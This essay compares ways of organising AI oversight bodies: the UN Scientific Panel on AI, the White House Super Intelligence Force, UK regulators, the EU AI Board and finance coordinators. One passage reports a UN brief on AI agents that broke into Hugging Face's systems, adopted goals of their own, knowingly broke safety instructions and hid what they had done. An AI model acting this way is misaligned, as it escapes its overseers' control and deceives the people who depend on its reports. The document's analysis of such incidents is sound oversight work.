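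*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposes four permanent working groups. Morse, Trager and Lall wrote it in April 2025 for the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative, while governments were still negotiating the panel's design. Each group would have 15 to 20 experts, no more than three of them with ties to industry or civil society. A member of a central expert committee would chair each group, and an outside organisation would supply the vice-chair so that the group would retain knowledge when individual experts left.

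| Working group | Main task | Suggested vice-chair |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities and risks | Define risk; propose thresholds; cover malicious use, malfunction and loss of control | The UK's AI Security Institute |
| Impacts | Track effects on the economy and society, including jobs, privacy and climate | UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency |
| Accessibility | Help workers and governments to use AI | The UN Development Programme |
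| Sustainable development | Collect examples of AI serving the UN's development goals | The International Telecommunication Union |

Each group would meet every two weeks, report after six months and update its findings six months later. The expert committee would combine the results into one annual report, as the IPCC's core team does for its synthesis. An advisory council of 40 governments would then review it. A government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would require the votes of two-thirds of the council. The IPCC works by consensus, but Morse and her co-authors chose a supermajority because consensus would take too long for a yearly report.

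Only the first two groups in the proposal correspond to steps. The last is organised around a purpose, and no group would work on prevention or response. The proposal also splits employment, assigning job losses to the impacts group and retraining to the accessibility group. It puts privacy under impacts and malicious use under risks, but does not mention mental health or warfare. The UN General Assembly created a single panel of 40 experts in August 2025, without fixing these four groups in advance.

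### The White House Super Intelligence Force

The White House's Super Intelligence Force divides its work mainly by function, and it has to act as well as assess. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. President Trump directed the Force's formation in an executive order of 29 September 2026. He announced its leaders on 4 October, and it reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026).

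Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's reporting on the charter, lists the main terms. Wiles may extend the Force's 120-day term, which otherwise ends on 12 February 2027, or pass its functions to another agency. Members come from across the government, including the health department and the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications. The Force covers threats to financial services, energy, transport, agriculture and emergency services, with special attention to biosecurity and the water supply. It must also write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity, threats to civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the effects of excessive regulation.

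The day after the first meeting, Clayton described on CNBC how the Force had divided its work. The broadcaster CNA summarised his remarks and the White House's account.

| Part of the Force | Who leads it | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and response committee | Emil Michael, head of technology at the Defense Department | Warnings from AI companies about breaches and other incidents |
| Critical infrastructure committee | Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office | Sectors the country depends on, such as energy and banking |
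| Law enforcement and responsibility committee | Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Coordination between the Justice Department, the FTC and other agencies |
| Working group on the accord | Clayton, with National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross | Putting into practice the voluntary accord that AI companies signed in September |
| Risk study | David Sacks, the administration's former AI coordinator | An assessment of the main risks |

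Reporting, response, law enforcement and the risk study are types of work, but critical infrastructure is a group of industries, so the division is only partly by type of work. It does not follow expertise closely either. The country's National Cyber Director works on the accord, while the head of the personnel office leads on power grids and banks. The committees are made up of senior officials, who would have to get their technical knowledge from agency staff and outside advisers.

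The President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology will write the risk study. Gold lists the study's three areas as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and technologies with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The council is an advisory committee under the 1972 Act, so it should have to debate its findings in public. The Act does not require the Force's own committees, which consist of officials, to meet in public.

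The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), and its first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Its leaders have still warned AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would act against any wrongdoing, so enforcement depends on the laws those agencies already have. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the initiative lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

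The response side has developed fastest since then. On 13 October the attorney general, Todd Blanche, signed a memorandum creating a separate task force inside the Justice Department, and the department announced the task force on 5 November. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* lists the FBI and the department's criminal, civil, antitrust, fraud and national security divisions among its members. The new task force absorbed an AI task force that the department had set up in January, and it is the department's main contact with the Force.

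The DOJ task force is a good example of division by type of work. Prosecutors in different offices might investigate the same AI company for fraud, a network attack and a breach of competition law. When the task force asks them to, they must notify it on opening an AI case and again before they bring charges or settle, so it can sort out overlaps. They may skip this in an emergency, such as an imminent threat to public safety. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists the other tasks in the memorandum, including recommending enforcement priorities and writing guidance on how to prosecute AI-related crime. One body can coordinate cases for every kind of offence because the procedure hardly changes from one to the next.

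The Force itself met again on 12 November. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that Michael described progress on national standards for how developers report safety incidents. Members also discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. Both items were about incidents and attacks, which suggests the Force regards dealing with these as its main job.

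### Subjects without a committee

Critics of this approach worry that a subject without a committee loses its advocate. If no member is responsible for raising mental health, members will discuss it after every subject that someone is responsible for raising. Democrats expressed the same concern about workers in a letter to the Federal Reserve, which Bracken reported.

The Force's own list of committees and tasks gives the critics a good deal of support.

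| Subject | Who is responsible for it in the Force |
|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | The committees on incidents and infrastructure, and one area of the risk study |
| Employment | Nobody inside it; the Labor Department is to receive reports on workforce effects |
| Surveillance | No committee; the final report must cover threats to civil liberties |
| Mental health | No committee; the health department is a member |
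| Warfare | No committee on the military's own use of AI, though defence officials are members |

Only cybersecurity clearly has a body within the Force responsible for it. The Labor Department is responsible for employment but is outside the Force, and the published accounts do not explain what it must do with the findings it receives or whether it will send back its conclusions in time for the final report. A department that receives findings is also in a weaker position than a committee that helps write them.

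Surveillance is the most awkward case. Civil liberties are part of the final report, and the Force plans to consult civil liberties advocates, according to NDTV. But they are not one of the three areas in the risk study, and no committee has announced that it will cover them. The officials who would write about them include the head of the intelligence agencies and a representative of the National Security Agency, which runs some of the world's most powerful surveillance systems. The FBI, which also uses surveillance technology, sits on the Justice Department's task force. Blanche aimed that task force at foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters, so it has little reason to examine police misuse of facial recognition.

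Defenders of this approach can reply that the gaps come from the Force's priorities. Trump created it after AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and an administration with those worries could just as easily have set up subject panels on cybersecurity, biosecurity and infrastructure and left out mental health. A subject panel does not guarantee results either, as cybersecurity in Washington State showed.

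They can also point out that a subject may do well inside a broader group. The IPCC has no working group on mental health, but the impacts group's 2022 report has a chapter on health and wellbeing. The report's summary for policymakers, which governments approved line by line, includes the finding that climate change has harmed people's mental health in the regions assessed. Ferguson's committee could do something similar for chatbots, because its work includes consumer protection as well as law enforcement, according to the White House's account of the first meeting. In September 2025 the FTC, with Ferguson as chair, ordered seven companies to explain how they check companion chatbots for harm to children and teenagers. A case about a chatbot that deepened a user's delusions could likewise reach his committee as a complaint about a consumer product.

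The reply is fair about the structure, but it depends on an outline of subjects that the Force has not yet published. The IPCC's governments agree a chapter outline years ahead, so anyone can see that health is included, who is writing about it and whether the chapter was delivered. Without such an outline, a list of steps such as reporting, response and enforcement can look complete while leaving out whole subjects. In a list of subject panels, the absence of mental health would be obvious.

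Founders who divide by type of work can avoid most of this by listing the subjects each group must cover and requiring an entry on each, even if the entry only reports that the group found no new evidence. Someone would then have to write the entry on surveillance, and readers could ask that person why it was short. The Force could still do this before February by naming an author for each part of its final report, starting with civil liberties.

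## The case for one expert body with temporary working groups

A list of required subjects guarantees attention only to those its drafters thought of. A government that drew up such a list in 2023, or set up a panel for each item on it, would probably have had chatbots in mind. By 2026 much of the concern was about agents, AI systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. A founder who expects more such changes can give one committee a broad remit and let it form a working group for each question as it comes up. The committee can change a group's task or close it at the next meeting, while changing a standing panel's remit may take an order from a minister, or a new law if a statute created the panel.

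A single committee can also move its experts between working groups. When a software security specialist finishes the work on network attacks, she can join the group on AI agents the following week. A separate panel on agents would have to recruit her and check her for conflicts of interest again.

A single expert body also gives governments one assessment. If the panels were separate, an employment panel might describe a model as too unreliable to replace office staff while a cybersecurity panel describes the same model as dangerously capable. Both could be right, but a minister would have to work out how. In a single body, the experts have to reconcile the two findings before they publish.

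One weakness of this model is that each group has limited depth of expertise. If 40 experts divide into seven groups, each group has about six people, compared with about 16 on an EFSA panel. A group that small working on AI and individual wellbeing may include only one psychiatrist, or none.

### How the UN panel organised itself

The fullest recent example is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The panel is permanent but can form working groups as needed, according to its *FAQ*. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members. The Secretary-General proposed the members, with no more than two of any nationality, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, who also chairs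 the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel assesses existing research and does not prescribe policy. Its first report was due at a meeting of governments in Geneva in early July, so 40 people who mostly did not know each other had about four months to write it. The co-chairs described the process to the General Assembly on 19 June. These details come from an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

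The members chose seven themes together. Bengio said they looked for the subjects that matter most to policy, since much published AI research is irrelevant to government decisions. Members then ranked the working groups and chose where they thought their expertise would help most. This was probably faster than waiting for a secretariat to match people to subjects, and people tend to work harder on a subject they have picked. But a theme that few members rank highly could end up short of people, and nobody outside the panel checks whether, for example, the mental health group includes a clinician.

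To prevent gaps and duplication, the members agreed unanimously that any member could read any group's drafts, attend its meetings and keep track of its decisions. Each group had a facilitator, who volunteered. Facilitators kept their groups on schedule, made sure drafts circulated and brought problems to a weekly plenary. They had no extra say over the content, and another member of the group often presented its work. Bengio had far more power over the International AI Safety Report than the facilitators had over their groups' drafts.

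In April the panel met in person in Madrid, with less than three months left. Members created an eighth group there, which Bengio called the "agile" group. It had at least one volunteer from each of the existing seven and met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions, pass information between the groups and pick up tasks that nobody had taken on. Any member could attend.

Most members therefore had two or three meetings a week, on top of reading and drafting. Morse and her co-authors had expected working groups to meet only every two weeks. Ressa told the General Assembly that there had been "moments of hair-tearing frustration". Bengio called the Madrid meeting vital and asked governments to pay for more like it.

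The system gives members equal rights, though not necessarily equal influence. Members who had time for the editorial group in June helped make decisions that others would learn about at the next plenary. Facilitators and volunteers also did work that a larger secretariat might have done. A national committee could easily copy these rules, but its members would have to give up a good part of each week, which would exclude many practising doctors and engineers.

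### From seven groups to seven chapters

The UN Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026. The report's third part has seven chapters, one for each working group's theme. Other parts draw the themes together, with sections on agents, the concentration of AI development in a few companies and countries, and gaps in the evidence.

| Chapter | Length in pages | Which of the five risks fits there |
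|---|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | 4 | None directly; it covers what models can do |
| Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | None directly; it covers uses of AI |
| Economic implications | 1 | Employment |
| Security, systems and environmental implications | 3 | Cybersecurity |
| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | Surveillance |
| Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety | 2 | Mental health |
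| Management, governance and reliability | 3 | None directly; it covers how to govern AI |

Warfare is missing because the founding resolution limits the panel to non-military uses.

Employment has the shortest chapter, although it was among the subjects governments raised most often at the June briefing. This may be partly because, as members wrote elsewhere in the report, the evidence does not yet allow a clear conclusion about the effects on the labour market. Still, a labour panel with its own report would have had room to explain which studies disagree and why.

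Mental health received better coverage than its place in the table suggests, and the findings reached governments without a separate mental health panel. The chapter on flourishing covers companion chatbots and the use of general chatbots for therapy, which the FDA's committee had to leave out in November 2025. The members wrote that at least 24 per cent of adults in the United States use chatbots for therapy or companionship, and that studies have found harmful responses in 9 per cent of interactions. They also warned that chatbots which agree with whatever users say can encourage paranoid and suicidal thinking.

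The same chapter has a sentence that a specialist panel would probably have caught. In a paragraph on how generative AI can help with mental health, the members wrote that the FDA has approved several "AI-based digital assistants". A reader could easily conclude that the agency has approved chatbots as therapists, but as of November 2025 it had authorised no generative AI for this purpose. The members may have meant older kinds of software, but the difference matters to a health ministry deciding whether to pay for a chatbot.

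The UN had described the July document on its website as the panel's first annual report, but the panel published it as a preliminary one. In its press release, the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026) promised the first comprehensive report in 2027. Governments will discuss that report at their second Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in New York in May 2027. Before then, the co-chairs want to consult experts and other interested people outside the panel, but in June they had no formal system for doing so. The panel also plans more thematic briefs.

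### A quick response in September

The panel has already changed its plans once. In July the members listed topics for possible briefs, including the environment, child safety, whether governance measures work, and the use of AI in courts and financial markets. The first brief, published on 21 September, instead assessed how AI agents that OpenAI was testing that summer had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers.

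The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the brief. According to Bengio, researchers had long warned that people could lose control of an AI system if it had a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that let it do so. He said that all three came together outside a laboratory in the incident the brief discusses. The brief defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. It does not predict a severe case, and it separates what the incident shows from what could happen with more capable agents.

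The panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and, more seriously in its view, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. Security engineers could have established the first point without help, but the second needed people who understand how developers train models. A single body had both kinds of expert and could put them to work on the same document without negotiating with another committee, which is good evidence for the flexibility that supporters promise.

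The panel gave up some checking to publish quickly. It released the brief as an "advance unedited version", and thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It also published during the week when world leaders gather at the UN, when a brief gets the most attention and mistakes would be hardest to correct. A parent body that wants fast answers from temporary groups should probably mark those answers as provisional, as the panel did, and set a date for a checked version.

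A body that publishes one report can still send mixed messages. The press release said that the traditional model of safeguarding is "unravelling". At an event in New York the same day, Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, was asked about former employees of AI companies who had warned that the technology could kill everyone. She replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. Ressa also criticised the way people talk about AI risk, and Bengio asked for a rational discussion that includes both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks. These views are compatible with the brief, but the two headlines might suggest otherwise.

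### Disagreement, evidence and interests

A week after the July report, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not established the panel's independence. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so at least one of these critics had supported the idea.

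Tucker and his co-authors objected that nobody had explained the report's priorities. It emphasises the most capable models and catastrophic risks, and gives less space to the everyday harms of systems already in use. This emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Tucker and his co-authors did not question those members' integrity, but readers cannot tell whether the order of topics reflects the evidence or the members' interests unless the panel explains how it ranked them. Bengio's description of how the members chose seven themes explains why there is a group on the economy, but not why its chapter is a quarter as long as the one on AI science.

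The critics also thought that the panel had smoothed over disagreement. Its job includes recording where scientists disagree, yet the report presents a "broad consensus" and notes that no member is expected to endorse every point. Ressa had told the General Assembly in June that agreement across national lines had been remarkably easy on most issues, but that 40 scientists who must agree will "build toward the center". She said governments should therefore read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

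Her warning is honest, but a minister planning for a bad outcome also needs to know how far above the floor the more worried members are and why the others disagree with them, and the single voice leaves this out. Ressa also said that any member could refuse to support a particular wording and that this dissent "stays visible". That may be true inside the panel, but the critics found only the general note in the published text. EFSA records minority views with its opinions, and the UN panel could do the same without changing its structure.

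Tucker and colleagues pointed out an inconsistency in the report's use of evidence. It warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on developers or people close to them for evidence of what AI can do. One of their examples is weaker than the others, because the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months appears to come from METR, a research organisation that tests models and is separate from the companies that build them. Their general point holds, and it would apply equally to five standing panels, since the developers would still have the data.

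The panel also relied on Bengio's other report, the International AI Safety Report, for its account of capabilities and risks, as Ressa acknowledged. Governments should therefore not count agreement between the two documents as independent confirmation.

Conflicts of interest are the most serious of these problems. Panel members must disclose their interests, but the critics found no individual declarations in the report. The report lists the panel's donors (the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund) but not how much they gave or on what conditions. Four of the 40 members work mainly for a large US technology company, according to Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank.

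At the June briefing, the European Union's representative asked how the panel handles conflicts of interest in practice, and what keeps organisations connected to members out of its internal discussions. On independence, Ressa replied that the panel has a balanced membership, and that members serve as individuals, draft collectively and keep in touch with every region. Collective drafting does make it harder for one company's employee to slip in a favourable sentence, but outsiders still can't tell from any of this which members have a stake in a particular finding.

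Open meetings also make conflicts of interest harder to manage, because an employee of an AI company who sits on the UN panel can follow all seven groups, whereas a member of one standing panel would see only that panel's drafts. A founder who adopts open meetings should also adopt a rule from elsewhere, such as the NAIAC charter's exclusion of conflicted members from the quorum. Tucker and his co-authors proposed published declarations for every member and a standing conflict-of-interest committee that could require members to step aside. They also wanted the panel to publish its methods and meeting summaries, and to use pooled funds so that no government's money pays for a particular piece of work.

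### The missing rules of procedure

Many of these problems arise because the resolution that created the panel did not say how it should make its rules of procedure. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained that governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. In the UN's climate and biodiversity panels, a plenary of all member governments decides the rules on conflicts of interest, the approval of reports and the role of experts. The AI panel has to write its own rules, under its two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs.

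In the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a loose link to the panel so they could give it some guidance, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed on keeping technology companies at a distance. Governments also wanted to insulate the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. They did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone, but the head of that office now coordinates it, with staff from two other agencies. According to the panel, the secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve its findings. Tucker and his co-authors still want a formal separation between the two.

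The lack of rules has had some advantages. The members could create an editorial group in Madrid in April and use it immediately, and they could drop their list of planned briefs when agents broke into Hugging Face. On the climate panel, governments would have had to agree to such changes first. But future co-chairs could abandon the open meetings just as easily, and members who lose an argument about wording have no published appeal procedure.

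Founders can combine fixed rules with flexibility. They could set the rules on conflicts of interest, dissent and publication before the first meeting, because those rules protect the public and should not depend on who is in the chair. They could then let the members decide the number, subjects and lifespan of working groups, where flexibility is useful.

### The UK's emergency advisers in the pandemic

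The United Kingdom uses a more temporary version of this design. The government calls together its Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) when it needs scientific advice in a crisis, chooses experts to suit the crisis, and stands the group down afterwards. SAGE advised on volcanic ash in 2010 and on the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011. It began meeting about Covid-19 in January 2020 and met more than 100 times.

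Sub-groups did much of the detailed work. One brought together epidemic modellers from several universities, who ran separate models and then agreed a joint statement on what their results had in common. Another advised on how people would behave. SAGE also drew on the health department's standing committee on new respiratory viruses. Other groups followed as questions came up, including ones on social care, children, and how the virus spreads indoors.

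A sub-group's paper normally went to SAGE, which discussed it and recorded its conclusions in the minutes. SAGE's co-chairs, Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, then took the advice to ministers. Ministers therefore heard one position and learned about disagreements among the scientists mainly from these two. The public saw little of this at first, because the government did not publish SAGE's minutes regularly until the end of May 2020.

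The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Heather Hallett, published its first report, on preparations before the pandemic, in July 2024. It found that groupthink had weakened expert advice, that advisers had too little freedom to express different views, and that ministers did not challenge them enough. Its November 2025 report, on political decisions, was more favourable to SAGE. Hallett found that the group had given high-quality advice at great speed, but that ministers had made it less useful by failing to set clear objectives. She recommended recruiting experts openly and including representatives of the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

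An AI body would have the same problem with objectives. Experts asked whether a new model is dangerous can list what it might do, but they cannot recommend a safeguard until a minister decides which harms the government most wants to prevent and what it will give up to prevent them. SAGE's remit also left out economics, so ministers had to weigh its advice on lockdowns against economic analysis that no comparable group had reviewed. The UN panel avoids that gap by covering economic questions itself, though it gave them only a page.

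SAGE was also less temporary than it looked. The modelling group and the committee on respiratory viruses could start work quickly because both existed before the emergency. A body that plans to answer questions about AI with temporary groups would be wise to keep at least one permanent group for network attacks, because it may have only days to advise on them and few independent experts are available at short notice.

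## The case for leaving each subject to its existing regulator, with a coordinator

Supporters of this approach argue that AI needs no new panels, only a coordinator for the agencies that already handle each subject. National cyber agencies have staff on duty when an attack begins, and other agencies have legal powers that an advisory panel lacks. Labour inspectors can enter a workplace, medical regulators can keep a device off the market, and privacy authorities can fine a company and order it to delete data.

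Suppose a recruitment tool rejects women more often than men. A panel can describe the problem and recommend a remedy, but an equality regulator can investigate the employer and take it to court, under a law that applies whether a manager or a program made the decision. The regulator also knows how employers recruit, which a new AI body would have to learn. A new body would also struggle to define its remit, because most software will soon contain some AI.

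The coordinator would keep definitions consistent, decide who takes disputed cases, and notice cases nobody has taken. But existing laws mostly give regulators power over employers, hospitals, broadcasters and others who use a model, and may give them none over the company that trained it.

### The United Kingdom's policy

In March 2023 the UK government published a white paper that asked regulators to apply five principles to AI within their own fields: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and a way for people to contest decisions. The paper proposed no AI regulator and no immediate legislation. *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*, a law firm's article on Mondaq, says that ministers gave flexibility, agility and innovation as their reasons, and that the firm worried at the time about issues "falling between the gaps".

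An earlier official review had also decided against a new regulator. According to ITPro's *MPs claim AI 'doesn't need' a new regulator*, the review concluded that all regulators must adapt to AI in their own sectors. It also backed plans to turn the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation into an independent statutory adviser to regulators. The government left AI to the existing regulators but never carried out the plans for the centre.

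Lord Harper, a member of the government that introduced the policy, still defended it in June 2026. He told the House of Lords that existing regulators should adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation. He also opposed a single AI regulator (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

At least 13 UK regulators have remits that relate to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. Four of them coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The competition authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator (Ofcom) founded it in July 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority joined the following year. The forum has no legal powers of its own and cannot instruct its members. The members agree a yearly plan, assign their own staff to joint projects and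 publish joint papers. In 2024 they opened a trial advice service that let a start-up whose product fell under two or more of them send one question and get one answer.

In November 2026 Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK. The Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* describes how the four regulators worked together on it and then each issued a statement. The CMA reminded businesses that consumer law applies to AI agents, and said that Meta had changed Muse's terms to make them fairer. The UK model worked well here, because regulators used existing law to improve a new product at launch. But they had no power to make Meta submit the agent for a safety test before launch.

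Most of the 13 regulators are outside the forum, including the medical devices regulator and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces discrimination law. The EHRC worked with the forum on one project about fairness in AI.

### Gaps in employment and public services

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights started an inquiry into this arrangement in July 2025. At one hearing, transcribed in *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said that the UK regulates AI "only incidentally and not well". He said that no regulator covers many of the settings where AI matters most, including employment, recruitment, and the administration of benefits and tax.

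The case for relying on existing regulators is a little overstated for employment. The EHRC can enforce the Equality Act against employers, and the ICO can act on how they use workers' data. But neither has primary responsibility for checking how employers use software to hire, monitor and discipline people, so a worker with a complaint about all three would have to split it between the two regulators.

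The evidence on public services is more alarming. EHRC chair Mary-Ann Stephenson described a tax authority project to catch people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 per cent of the cases, the claimants had not left permanently. Some had flown out and come home across the Irish land border, and the data did not show their return. Silkie Carlo, who runs the campaign group Big Brother Watch, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that an algorithm at the Department for Work and Pensions had wrongly flagged 200,000 people for benefit reviews.

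Carlo also estimated from police figures that facial recognition had scanned about 3 million people in 2025 by late October, and that fewer than one scan in a thousand led to an arrest. Police first used live facial recognition in 2016, but Stephenson said the government was only now looking into how to regulate it.

Her own organisation, the EHRC, shows why a regulator with the right powers may still do little. Its budget has stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, which she called a 35 per cent cut, while its duties have grown. Ofcom, by contrast, has around 100 technology experts and about 60 working on AI and machine learning, though the 60 may be included in the 100. Relying on existing regulators therefore gives each subject as much attention as its regulator can afford, and discrimination at work gets less than online safety.

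Funding alone would not solve every problem. Ravi Naik, a data and AI lawyer, asked the Joint Committee on Human Rights whether a regulator examining a welfare system could scrutinise the technology properly or would defer to it. He also pointed out that UK statutes define AI in several inconsistent ways, which a coordinator with some authority could fix fairly cheaply.

Three regulators described the limits of their powers to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 4 February 2026, in a session transcribed as *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom said that its powers apply to particular uses of AI in its sectors, and that some chatbots and image generators do not fall squarely within its online safety remit. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, asked whether any of the three could approve or refuse a new AI product before its release, and none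 could. A company must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO has no veto.

Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which every developed country gives a dedicated regulator. Breeze replied that AI might be more like electricity, which governments regulate mainly through the sectors that use it. Both comparisons partly fit, because a developer releases a model much as a drug company releases a drug, and people then use it for as many purposes as they use electricity.

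### The call for a single regulator

The Joint Committee on Human Rights sided with Chakrabarti in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. It found that "no single body co-ordinates regulation of AI" and that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations are often poorer and less able to spot the risks.

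The committee called for an AI Bill and an independent regulator with much stronger powers than any coordinator. Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* lists them. The new body would:

- test AI systems, and approve high-risk uses in advance;
- block a launch, or order a system off the market, if the risks are unacceptable;
- publish mandatory codes of practice and punish companies that break them;
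- receive complaints about AI, and order remedies without leaving the person affected with a large legal bill.

Developers of powerful models would also have to submit new ones for testing by the government's AI Security Institute, which now relies on their cooperation.

The witnesses from existing regulators were less keen. Breeze said that Ofcom would want any coordinating body to delegate to it whatever fell within its expertise. Stephenson said that the government should first give existing regulators enough money, including money to work together. The ICO considered AI's privacy problems complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". These organisations would lose responsibilities to a new regulator, so their preference is weak evidence, but their point about expertise may still be right. The lawyers Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, make the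 same point from outside government, warning that one body covering every sector could lack specialist knowledge and lead to "a one-size-fits-all approach".

Ministers had already promised part of what the committee wanted. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, quotes the King's Speech of July 2024, which announced legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No such Bill has followed. In its reply to the committee, published in November 2026, the government did not commit to an AI Bill, a statutory oversight body or a legal basis for the AI Security Institute. It said only that it would keep the framework under review.

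The government seems to accept the need for a coordinator. At the end of November Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced an AI Cabinet Committee that he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A committee of ministers can settle disputes between departments and find money for a neglected regulator. But the committee cannot tell Ofcom or the ICO which cases to take, because they are independent of ministers, and workers cannot take complaints to it.

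### The European Union's national authorities and AI Board

The EU's AI Act keeps existing authorities but gives them a new law to enforce. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale and can order a company to correct or withdraw them. If AI is part of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, the authority for that product normally checks it. Financial supervisors do this for banks. For sensitive police and border uses, governments must choose the data protection authority or another authority with similar independence.

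By September 2025 Ireland had named 15 existing bodies to enforce the EU AI Act, including its central bank, data protection commission and medicines regulator, and planned a national AI office to coordinate them. Spain instead created a dedicated AI agency. Many governments missed the August 2025 deadline for naming their regulators.

The European Artificial Intelligence Board coordinates the national authorities. Each government sends one representative, one of whom chairs it. The European Commission's AI Office provides the secretariat and attends without a vote. The Act requires two standing sub-groups:

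- **Market surveillance:** the authorities that check systems on sale meet to compare cases, agree on common approaches and plan joint checks.
- **Notified bodies:** these are the private or public organisations that certify some high-risk products before sale, and the sub-group brings together the national authorities that approve and monitor them.

The Board may add other sub-groups, standing or temporary, to examine specific issues. It can invite members of an advisory forum, which includes companies, academics and campaign groups, to attend these sub-groups as observers. The sub-groups cannot investigate a company, fine it or overrule a national authority. The Board itself can only advise, through opinions and recommendations.

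That is still more than the British forum offers. Every country has to take part, and all of them enforce the same text, so when two authorities disagree, they disagree about what one law means. The Board can also work with coordinators in other fields. Manufacturers needed a single answer on how the AI Act and the medical device laws fit together, which neither the Board nor the EU's coordination group for medical devices could have given alone, so the two published joint guidance in June 2025.

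The EU leaves most uses of AI to national and sector authorities, but the Commission's AI Office supervises the developers of general-purpose models across the Union. The office can demand documents, test models and ask for fines, and an independent scientific panel can alert it to risks.

### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Governments have combined separate regulators with a coordinator for longer in finance than in AI. Before 2008, several US agencies each supervised part of the financial system, and none was responsible for the whole. The insurer AIG had sold contracts that protected other firms against losses on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt. State commissioners supervised its insurance companies, and a small federal agency for savings banks supervised the group. Neither stopped the contracts from endangering much of the banking system, and the government had to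 rescue AIG in September 2008.

Congress kept the separate regulators and in 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council above them. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other voting members are the heads of eight agencies, including the Federal Reserve, and an independent member with expertise in insurance.

The council divided its staff work among committees. A deputies committee of senior officials prepared the council's decisions and oversaw the other committees, and a systemic risk committee looked for threats that cross the agencies' boundaries. Other committees handled data, payment and clearing systems, rules for large firms, and which companies outside banking needed stricter supervision. The council organized these committees by task, while its members stayed in charge of their own industries. In December 2025 the council announced a working group on AI.

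The council has two main powers. It can place a large non-bank company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if two-thirds of its voting members, including the chair, agree. It can also recommend a rule to a regulator, which must then adopt it or explain in writing why not.

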